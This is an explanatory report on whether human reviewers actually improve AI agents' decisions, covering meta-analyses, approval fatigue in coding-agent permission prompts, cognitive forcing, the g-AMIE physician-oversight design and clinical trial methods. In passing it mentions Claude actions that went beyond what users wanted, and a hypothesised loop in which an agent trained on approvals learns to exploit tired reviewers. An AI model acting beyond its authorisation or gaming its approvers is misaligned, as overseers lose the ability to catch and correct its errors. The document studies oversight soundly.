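A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the results were on very different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality, the researchers converted each to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. On average, the human-AI pair did better than the human alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

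Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind behind current agents. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents search for papers, screen them and extract the numbers, repeating the process as new studies appear. The run of 26 October 2026 went through 15,495 records and kept 420 peer-reviewed papers, with 1,955 results.

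People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people working without it. Only 171 results, fewer than a tenth of the total, included a measurement of the AI alone, so only these could show whether the person was adding anything to what the AI would have done alone. In these, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

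The negative result is fairly robust, since it shrinks but remains negative (−0.20) when the researchers exclude eight outlying experiments. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The AI agents may also have missed or misread papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves and had an AI from a different company re-check another 30.

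The results behind both averages vary widely. In *AutoAnalysis*, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so an average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. A g of −0.35 is a good reason not to assume that a doctor's review improves the agent's prescriptions, though it doesn't mean that the review will make them worse.

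In the 2024 analysis, the variation seemed to depend partly on whether the person or the AI was better alone, and on the type of task. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust the AI. Pairs did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (−0.27), and may have done better when creating something open-ended (0.19, which could be chance).

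In the newer analysis, pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people alone, which was not the case in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divide up the work may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, the results suggest that splitting a job into steps works better than having a person approve the finished product. The earlier experiments found losses when the task was a choice between fixed options and the AI was the stronger partner. Approving a draft is that kind of choice, and the AI will more often be the stronger partner as agents improve.

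### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Three rates determine whether review raises accuracy. Let *e* be the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer replaces with a right decision (correct overrides), and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with a wrong one (false overrides). A final decision is right if the agent was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the agent was wrong and the reviewer put it right:

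accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ed*

The agent alone has an accuracy of 1 − *e*. Review improves on this only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 prescriptions and gets 10% wrong, and the doctor corrects 40% of the wrong drafts but introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones. She fixes 40 of the 100 wrong drafts and spoils 45 of the 900 correct drafts, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%. If she would have scored 80% alone, this is augmentation without synergy, because the two together are much more accurate than the doctor alone but slightly less accurate than the agent alone.

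With the same doctor and agents of different quality, the results are:

| Agent's error rate | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Agent alone | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 40 | 80% | 84% |
| 10% | 40 | 45 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2% | 8 | 49 | 98% | 93.9% |

The break-even error rate is *f*/(*d* + *f*), or about 11% for this doctor. With the weakest agent, the pair does better than either the doctor or the agent alone. With the best agent, the pair is almost 14 points better than the doctor alone but about four points worse than the agent alone. A hospital that compared doctors only with and without the agent would see the largest improvement with the best agent, and would miss that the doctor's review does the most harm there.

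In practice, *d* and *f* will change with the agent. The errors that remain in a better agent are probably harder to spot, and a doctor who rarely sees one may stop looking. She may also spoil fewer correct drafts. With the 2% agent, review would raise accuracy again if she spoiled fewer than about 0.8% of them. A hospital should therefore measure both rates again after a substantial update. It should also count an override as correct only if the replacement is right, because a doctor could reject the antibiotic for interacting with warfarin and then pick another that does too.

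Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study the same relationship for decisions with two options. They prove that a reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong can't be expected to beat an AI that is right more than half the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time and the reviewer follows a random 70% of its advice, the expected accuracy is 58%. They also show that a reviewer who overrides the AI more than twice as often as it is wrong must do worse than the AI alone, which gives hospitals a quick check. For example, if a doctor overrides 25% of drafts from an agent with a 10% error rate, then in every 100 drafts the doctor has corrected at most 10 wrong answers and replaced at least 15 right ones with wrong ones.

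The calculation so far treats every error as equally harmful. Let *A* be the average harm the doctor prevents by fixing an error, and *B* the average harm she causes by changing a right answer to a wrong one. Review then reduces harm if *edA* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fB*. With the 2% agent, *A* has to be a little over six times *B*. That is quite plausible if she catches dangerous drug interactions and her own mistakes are mostly choices of a slightly less suitable antibiotic.

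But *A* covers only the errors she catches. If the eight errors she fixes are unclear label instructions and she misses the warfarin error, the review is not worth having, however dangerous the agent's errors are on average. An officer's two kinds of error are harder to compare, because one may leave an enemy gun firing and the other may kill a family.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Two doctors who use the agent with a 10% error rate could both end up with 90% accuracy if one signs every draft and the other fixes 45 of the 100 wrong drafts but introduces errors into 45 of the 900 right ones. The agent has replaced only the doctor who signs everything. Schoeffer and colleagues point out more generally that when an AI is right 70% of the time, a person whose final accuracy is also 70% may have followed anywhere from 40% to 100% of its advice.

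On average, patients get equally good treatment either way, as long as the agent keeps working as it did in the test. If an update doubles its error rate, the doctor who signs everything will pass on every new error. We also can't say that she weighed the risks for a particular patient. A hospital or headquarters has to measure a person's influence directly to find out whether that person still decides.

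**Altering the advice.** The most direct test is to give comparable doctors the same case with different AI drafts, or to show the draft to some and withhold it from others. If their decisions follow the draft whatever it recommends, the AI is replacing their judgment. This test is much better than counting how often people agree with the AI. In the bail trial, judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it in about 75% of cases, but judges who didn't see it made the same choice about 70% of the time, so the advice had shifted decisions very little.

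This test can mislead because good advice ought to change people's minds. A doctor whose decisions never change is getting no support from the AI. The test therefore needs to include both right and wrong advice, with separate scores for each.

Laboratory studies usually have people make a decision, see the AI's advice and decide again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their own answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the AI's answer, so a doctor who first chose 10 mg, saw a recommendation of 20 mg and settled on 15 mg has moved halfway. Neither measure shows whether the change was an improvement.

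More informative measures use only the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when their first answers match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Suppose a doctor is initially wrong in 50 cases where the AI is right, and switches to the AI's answer in 40 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 80%. If she is initially right in 20 cases where the AI is wrong, and keeps her answer in 8 of them, her relative self-reliance is 40%. She benefits from the AI's good advice, but she gives up correct answers too easily when it is wrong.

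*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured this kind of reliance. Twenty had people decide before seeing the AI's advice, and twenty used novices rather than people who knew the field or the AI. Committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work, or cling to their first answer. The figures from these studies may therefore not apply to a doctor who sees the AI's draft as soon as she opens the record.

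*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures a person's share in a decision made with a machine. The share is the uncertainty that remains about the final decision once the machine's output is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the decision. It is 0 if the machine's output determines the decision and 1 if the output makes no difference. For example, if an agent recommends renewing half of all prescriptions, and the doctor overrides 5% of its recommendations to renew and 5% of its recommendations not to, her share is about 0.29.

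They applied the measure to a model of a weapon whose operator could always overrule it. Once the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator in telling targets from other objects, the operator's share fell below 20%. The model ignores time pressure and assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has independent evidence. In a later experiment, Douer and Meyer (2019) found that the model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual influence and with how responsible they felt (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*).

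This is a useful warning against treating the final say as proof of control, but the number measures how much influence a doctor has, not how well she uses it. The doctor with a 29% share would have the same share if she picked her overrides at random. A doctor who steps in once in 1,000 cases and saves a life each time would have a share close to zero.

**Agreement with wrong advice** comes closest to measuring automation bias. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice with an explanation but couldn't question the AI. On every item the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. People with the advice achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible from always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

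The results were much better when people could talk to the AI. In the main dataset, 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. They averaged 55.5% alone. Their scores rose by 24 percentage points with the stronger model and 16 with the weaker one, and they improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. Both models are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from clinical decisions. Using an approve button is also much more like receiving one-way advice than having a conversation, so the worse result for one-way advice may be more relevant to many agents.

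How often people agree with wrong advice can be a misleading measure of over-reliance on AI. Someone who rejects all advice gets a perfect score. Someone who would have made the same mistake alone counts as over-reliant, although the AI changed nothing. An officer with no other source of information will also score badly, whatever their judgment. And because a good AI rarely makes errors, testers usually have to invent some, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

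One measure is how much information the doctor seeks before signing. Software can log whether she opened the pharmacy record or asked the patient a question, but it can't log what she took in, and an experienced doctor may need to look at less. If a hospital sets a target for the number of records opened, doctors will open records just to meet it. Counting only information that did not come through the agent is more revealing.

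A team can also ask how much a person's information could add at best. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's actual decisions with the best possible combination of their own predictions and the AI's. If the ideal combination barely beats the AI alone, training reviewers to weigh its advice better will achieve little, and they need another source of evidence. If it is far better than reviewers' current decisions, the problem is how they use the information they already have.

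**Giving reasons.** A doctor who has made the decision herself should be able to name the facts that settled it and say what would have changed her mind. It is best to ask her before she sees the agent's explanation, since she may otherwise repeat it. But people can sincerely give reasons they made up after deciding, and a good clinician may recognise that something is wrong before she can say why. Confidence is a particularly bad substitute for reasons. In one of the studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, but adding an explanation raised only their confidence.

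People are also poor judges of how much of the work was theirs. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who introduced each requirement in 638 conversations with AI systems. The AI accounted for only 11–26% of the contribution to shaping goals overall, but its share grew as the requirements became more specific. When ten participants saw such an analysis of their own conversations, their estimates of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The sample is tiny, but the pattern is worrying for a commander, who may set the aim of an operation while the agent supplies the details that determine who gets hit.

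Testing people together with a good AI reveals little about the people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) defines the "AI floor" as the score someone would get by simply forwarding the AI's output. It shows that a floor of *c* multiplies the information a test question gives about a person by 1 − *c*/*P*, where *P* is that person's chance of success with the AI. If forwarding the output succeeds 90% of the time and a doctor using the AI succeeds 95% of the time, the question gives only about 5% of the information it would without the floor. A hospital would need a very large number of such cases to tell a careful doctor from one who copies the AI.

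The hospital can instead use cases that the agent gets wrong on its own, or switch the agent off and test what the doctor understands, as Peh and colleagues recommend. Repeating the test every year would also reveal deskilling. But a doctor who prescribes very well by herself may still approve the agent's mistakes, so the hospital has to test her with the agent as well. Riedl and Weidmann found that the ability to work with AI is partly separate from the ability to work alone. They estimate that at least 38% of the variation in how well people work with AI can't be predicted from how well they work alone.

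## Designing the review so that errors can be caught

A hospital that tests its doctors together with the prescribing agent may find that the doctors catch few of the agent's errors. The review may be so badly designed that even a careful doctor would miss most of them. In that case, the hospital can change the design instead of blaming the doctors and sending them for training.

### Why a reviewer can be present and still miss errors

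A doctor who used to write forty prescriptions a day and now reads forty drafts will be out of practice when one of them is wrong, an example of Bainbridge's irony of automation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out a further irony in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: organisations often buy AI to improve on their experts' judgment, then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes.

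Skills fade over months, but a reviewer can lose situation awareness, a grasp of what is going on and what matters, within a single shift. A doctor who takes the history herself hears that the patient was in hospital last month and notices that they seem unsure which medicines they take, but if she only reads the draft, she knows only what the agent wrote down. Similarly, an officer who starts looking only when the approval screen appears has missed the conflicting reports from two patrols over the previous hour.

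The draft also affects how she reads everything else, an effect called anchoring. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then mostly notices facts that fit it. Similarly, a doctor who has just read "uncomplicated infection" will tend to notice mostly the parts of the record that fit that diagnosis.

The best figures on approval fatigue come from software work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from August, reports 97%. These rates don't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. In a more telling experiment, researchers replaced one request partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous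 command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, an automated check that replaces most of these requests. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may do better. A doctor's forty drafts are fewer and more varied than a programmer's hundreds of commands. Still, the drop over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes cut back or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

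Fewer manual approvals don't always mean less oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users let more of an AI agent's actions through automatically but also interrupt it more often. Similarly, a doctor who skims hay fever renewals to read blood thinner prescriptions twice may be reviewing well.

### What an effective reviewer needs

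Sterz and colleagues argue that a person's oversight is effective if and only if they have four things:

- **Causal power**: they can change what the system does or what follows from it. A reject button that nobody acts on is only a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access**: they know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and know what would avert it.
- **Self-control**: they can decide on a course of action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the task. A job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails this condition.
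- **Fitting intentions**: they want to reduce the risk, and no other interest gets in the way.

In their account, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible, so a doctor who had no way to learn of the warfarin was neither an effective overseer nor responsible for missing it. That seems right, but it is a problem for a hospital that wants her signature to settle who was responsible. People seem to sense when these conditions are weaker. In a drone-oversight experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

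Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough to meet the four conditions, leaving that to the context. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on the conditions but uses different terms. To monitor a system, overseers must have the relevant information available, detect it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the capability (authority, skill and willingness) and an intervention that is feasible at that moment.

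When a doctor misses an error in an AI's draft, the right fix depends on why she missed it. Suppose she approves a draft recommending a drug that interacts with the warfarin her patient already takes. If no record she could open mentioned warfarin, the hospital needs better data. If the warfarin was listed on page nine of the record, the hospital needs a screen that shows it prominently. If she saw it but didn't know about the interaction, she needs training or a warning. If she knew about the interaction but approved the draft because rejecting it meant filling in a ten-minute form, the hospital should get rid of the form. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must justify every override in a report may stop overriding. A hospital that wants reasons for overrides should therefore also ask for reasons on a sample of approvals.

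### Making the reviewer think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a case before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, gave suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these at once, in some cases with a note of the AI's confidence. The others had to decide first and could then revise, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it. The results for picking the ingredient were:

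| | Right, all cases | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing deliberation more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. It did not significantly change accuracy over all cases. The figures imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. If both effects carried over to other systems, forcing would improve accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate from a task about food, but it is a good reason not to force doctors to deliberate over every draft from an accurate agent.

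The experiment found no significant differences between the three designs, so the choice has to be made on practical grounds. Having the doctor record her own view first does the most to prevent anchoring, and it shows what she thought before the agent influenced her. But it also means she does much of the work the agent was supposed to save. One compromise is to have her write down only the drug she would choose and the one fact she would check. A 30-second delay is easy to build, but a busy doctor will spend it on another patient. Giving advice only on request suits people who know when they need help, but someone who is confidently wrong won't ask for it.

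Participants also tended to like and trust a system less when they made good decisions despite its wrong suggestions. A hospital that chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore reject the design that helps reviewers catch the most errors. Forcing people to think was more helpful for those who enjoy effortful thinking, so it may help least with the reviewers who most need it.

Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on the plans that AI systems now draw up before they act. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a verdict, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and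 a control group did neither.

People who were asked about assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than people who were asked "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than the control group. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy scores, but lower odds of being right than the control group in a statistical model that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but these results are weak support for adding them to a prescribing screen. Forcing also failed in a 2026 experiment with heart sounds, which belongs with the trials of clinicians. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes other work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

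### Explanations, uncertainty and alternatives

An explanation should help a reviewer spot faulty reasoning, but checking it takes effort. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can also make people rely more on wrong advice, because people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Their own experiment can't separate the two effects, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also got an explanation.

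An AI agent's explanation is often a trace, a running record of the steps it took. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a Microsoft agent that browses the web. In the first, the existing trace was long and repetitive, and people missed small errors that mattered. Ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass ended in a wrong answer. One participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket held two.

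The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary that compared the task's requirements with what the agent had done. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. The final design, which listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster (Hedges' g of −0.65 for time) but had no meaningful effect on accuracy (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). Twelve people is too few for precise estimates, but greater confidence in wrong answers is a concern when a display is meant for checking.

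An explanation is more useful if it gives the doctor something to check outside the agent's account. For example, if the agent reports "Searched this hospital's record only; no outside pharmacy data", she knows to ask the patient about medicines from other pharmacies. She may simply accept a report that says only "No interacting medicines found". She should also check the order that reached the pharmacy, not the agent's description of it.

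Showing the agent's uncertainty could direct her attention to the cases that need it, but Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence for confidence scores as inconsistent. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a note of the AI's confidence did no better than an explanation alone. A score also can't alert her to information missing from the agent's data. For example, the agent may give the antibiotic a 98% confidence score because its data doesn't include the warfarin.

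Showing a reviewer several options stops a single recommendation from becoming the default. One method, conformal prediction, produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses. Sterz and colleagues cite work in which people were more accurate on certain tasks when they could choose only from the set. But a 95% set omits the right answer in about one case in twenty, and a person restricted to the set can't correct that error. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble earlier ones, which an enemy will try to prevent. If a patient takes warfarin and both suggested antibiotics interact with it, neither option is safe, so the screen should always include "none of these".

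### Asking less often

A gate stops an agent from taking a consequential action until someone approves it. The Singapore Consensus describes three tiers of safeguards in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for approval before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also return an action to the user, who can change it or add information, so a doctor could do more than approve or reject it.

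Gates save reviewers' attention for the decisions that need it, but someone has to predict which decisions those are, and an action that looks routine will pass without review. The timing of checks also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Checks placed at calculated points during the task cut the time to finish by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results concern time and preference, and a hospital would also need to know how many errors got through.

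People seem to engage more with larger questions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its permission requests. They probably rejected many of those plans because they wanted something else, rather than because they saw a danger, but a person who corrects a plan has read at least some of it.

In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and the reviewer then sees all the changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it because people can judge related actions better side by side. A doctor who sees one patient's five renewals on one screen may notice that two of the drugs interact, which she would miss if the renewals arrived an hour apart. A batch of fifty patients on the same drug lacks this advantage, and she may be tempted to click "approve all". A batch also can't include anything that takes effect before she reads it.

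### Who does the reviewing

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors the first one misses. If two doctors each independently catch 40% of wrong drafts, together they catch 64%. If both read the same summary on the same screen, they will miss many of the same errors, and each may check less carefully because the other is there. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility. The second doctor should therefore review the draft without seeing the first one's verdict, and preferably use another source of information, such as a phone call to the patient.

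The second reviewer could also be software. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the human testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have caught 89.6%. The check did worse in an earlier test on harder cases, 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It let 17% of them through, mostly because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

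The reviewer should also have nothing to gain from approving the AI's output. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager whose duty to hire the best candidates may conflict with the duty to correct an AI's unfairness. A doctor whose pay depends on drafts cleared per hour has a similar problem, as does a planning officer who has already promised the commander a target. Mitchell and colleagues would separate the roles and remove such productivity targets. However, outside reviewers know less about the case. A doctor from another clinic, for example, has never met the patient. For ordinary prescriptions, it is more practical to change how the hospital pays and assesses its own doctors, and to keep independent reviewers for the most serious decisions. Mitchell and colleagues present both the second reviewer and the separation of roles as untested proposals. They also list deliberately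 planted errors, breaks and practice without the AI, which help maintain a review once it is running.

### A full design: guardrailed AMIE

Google researchers have built and tested a system, guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), in which an AI interviews the patient and a physician must authorise any advice (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). It extends the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE).

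One AI agent takes the patient's history by text chat. A second screens each reply and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a recommendation for that patient. A third then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician later sees the note and the message on the same screen as the full transcript, so she can check the proposed diagnosis and plan against what the patient said. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no individual advice until the physician decides.

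The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

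g-AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups. Its leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, against 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. After review, raters approved of the overall quality in 68.3% of g-AMIE's cases, compared with 35.0% and 43.3%. The reviewing physicians sent its message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. Reviewing took them about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study.

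The results for the review itself are much less impressive. The physicians' edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases (all but about four) and made it worse in 21.7% (about thirteen). The physicians reliably corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the raters may have penalised edits made for brevity or billing. Even so, the quality of the final decisions seems to have come mostly from the AI's interview and draft.

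The comparison also probably underestimates the clinicians, as the paper acknowledges, because they were typing to patients under an unfamiliar rule. The more serious problem for review design is that the physicians saw g-AMIE's diagnosis before recording their own and couldn't ask the patient a quick question. An obvious next test would show them the transcript first, ask for a diagnosis, and only then reveal the AI's.

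### When tired approvals become training data

Suppose the agent's developer counts every signed draft as a success and trains the next version on it. A tired doctor signs a vague plan that an alert one would not, if it reads fluently. Training then favours whatever tired doctors sign, such as confident summaries, simplified plans that are easy to skim, and fewer interruptions. These make the next doctor less likely to look closely, so her approvals are even weaker evidence that the drafts were right.

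Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting the measure rather than doing the job. Here it exploits the person giving approval, and no developer has to intend it. They label the loop "potential" and argue for it by citing evidence for some of its links, for example that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, but they don't observe the whole loop in any agent.

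One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of a whole plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but experienced users interrupt agents more often, which suggests that some people do adapt.

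Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they argue that using explanations takes the same attention that long sessions wear down, and that no interface can fix an exhausting shift. The Microsoft studies support them on this point, since the improved display made people faster and more confident but not more accurate.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences depends on ratings from the same tired people. A further argument is that developers increasingly train on feedback from other AI systems, which makes human feedback a less reliable corrective. But that shift would also weaken the loop in which careless approvals shape the next version, because an approval does no harm to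 that version if nobody trains on it. A hospital can ask its vendor whether it trains on approvals. If it does, the contract could exclude approvals given within a few seconds from training and require the vendor to check a sample of approved drafts against an independent review.

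## Trials of clinicians working with AI

A process for reviewing AI output may look well designed and still let errors through. A clinic can find out only by having doctors use the process on cases where someone else knows the right answer. Researchers have published many trials of clinicians working with AI, but the trials compare such different things that a hospital could find one to support almost any purchase. Hospitals should therefore look at a trial's design before its result.

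### What each design choice can show

To test how well its doctors review the prescribing agent's drafts, the clinic would need some doctors working with the agent and some without it. It should also score the agent's drafts with no doctor involved, which any test for synergy requires. In a simulated trial, this takes almost no extra work. In live care, the clinic can save each draft before the doctor edits it and have independent physicians score it later. They can judge whether the draft was safe, but not what would have happened to the patient.

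The clinic also has to choose whether to randomise patients, doctors or whole clinics. If it randomises patients, each doctor will treat some with the agent and some without. Anything a doctor learns from the agent, such as always asking about blood thinners, will also improve her care of patients she treats without it, so the agent will look less useful than it is. Randomising doctors or whole clinics avoids most of this problem, but the trial then needs more doctors or clinics, because in a small trial one group may happen to contain the better doctors.

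Simulated cases have a known answer, every doctor can see the same ones, and mistakes harm nobody. But someone else has already collected the facts, and the doctor knows she is taking a test. The patient on warfarin is especially hard to simulate on paper, because mentioning the warfarin makes the error easy to catch, and leaving it out gives the doctor no way to learn about it, since she has nobody to ask.

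A good AI agent makes too few errors for a short trial to test whether doctors catch them, so researchers usually plant wrong advice. If they plant too much, doctors will realise that the system is unreliable and check its advice more carefully than they would at work. Researchers should not plant a dangerous prescription in live care unless someone other than the doctor being tested is certain to intercept it.

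A trial's comparison group determines what it can show about erroneous AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who receive erroneous advice with physicians who receive error-free advice. This design measures how much worse physicians perform with erroneous advice than with error-free advice. Testing whether erroneous advice is worse than no advice would require a third group working without AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to test a nudge intended to match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Testing whether a nudge does this requires giving physicians both correct and incorrect advice.

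Researchers sometimes hide whether AI or a person wrote a draft. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, in which cardiologists checking drafts of heart ultrasound reports could not tell AI drafts from human ones. The AI's reports were noninferior, meaning not worse than human ones by more than a set margin, and AI assistance made reporting more consistent. Hiding the source keeps a cardiologist's opinion of AI from affecting the score. But people can't defer to a machine if they don't know which drafts it wrote, so a trial like this may miss the automation bias that appears once every draft carries an AI label.

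Most trials measure accuracy rather than what happens to patients, largely because accuracy can be studied with a much smaller sample. Suppose doctors get 75% of cases right alone and 85% right with AI. A trial would need about 250 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI cut serious drug reactions from 2% of patients to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group for the same chance of detecting it. Both figures are too low because they ignore that one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

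*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. But they usually measured short-term performance at a task, and they defined effectiveness inconsistently. Short trials can't detect slow effects such as the loss of skill reported among endoscopists.

### Reviewing an AI that stops working

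Clinics may worry most about an AI agent that works well for months and then develops a fault. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated this in an experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half were abnormal. Participants listened through headphones, saw a visual display of the sound and could replay a recording as often as they liked. They had read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

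The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations by hand to control its errors. The recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to classify the recording first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected this second arrangement, a form of cognitive forcing, to help people catch the AI's errors.

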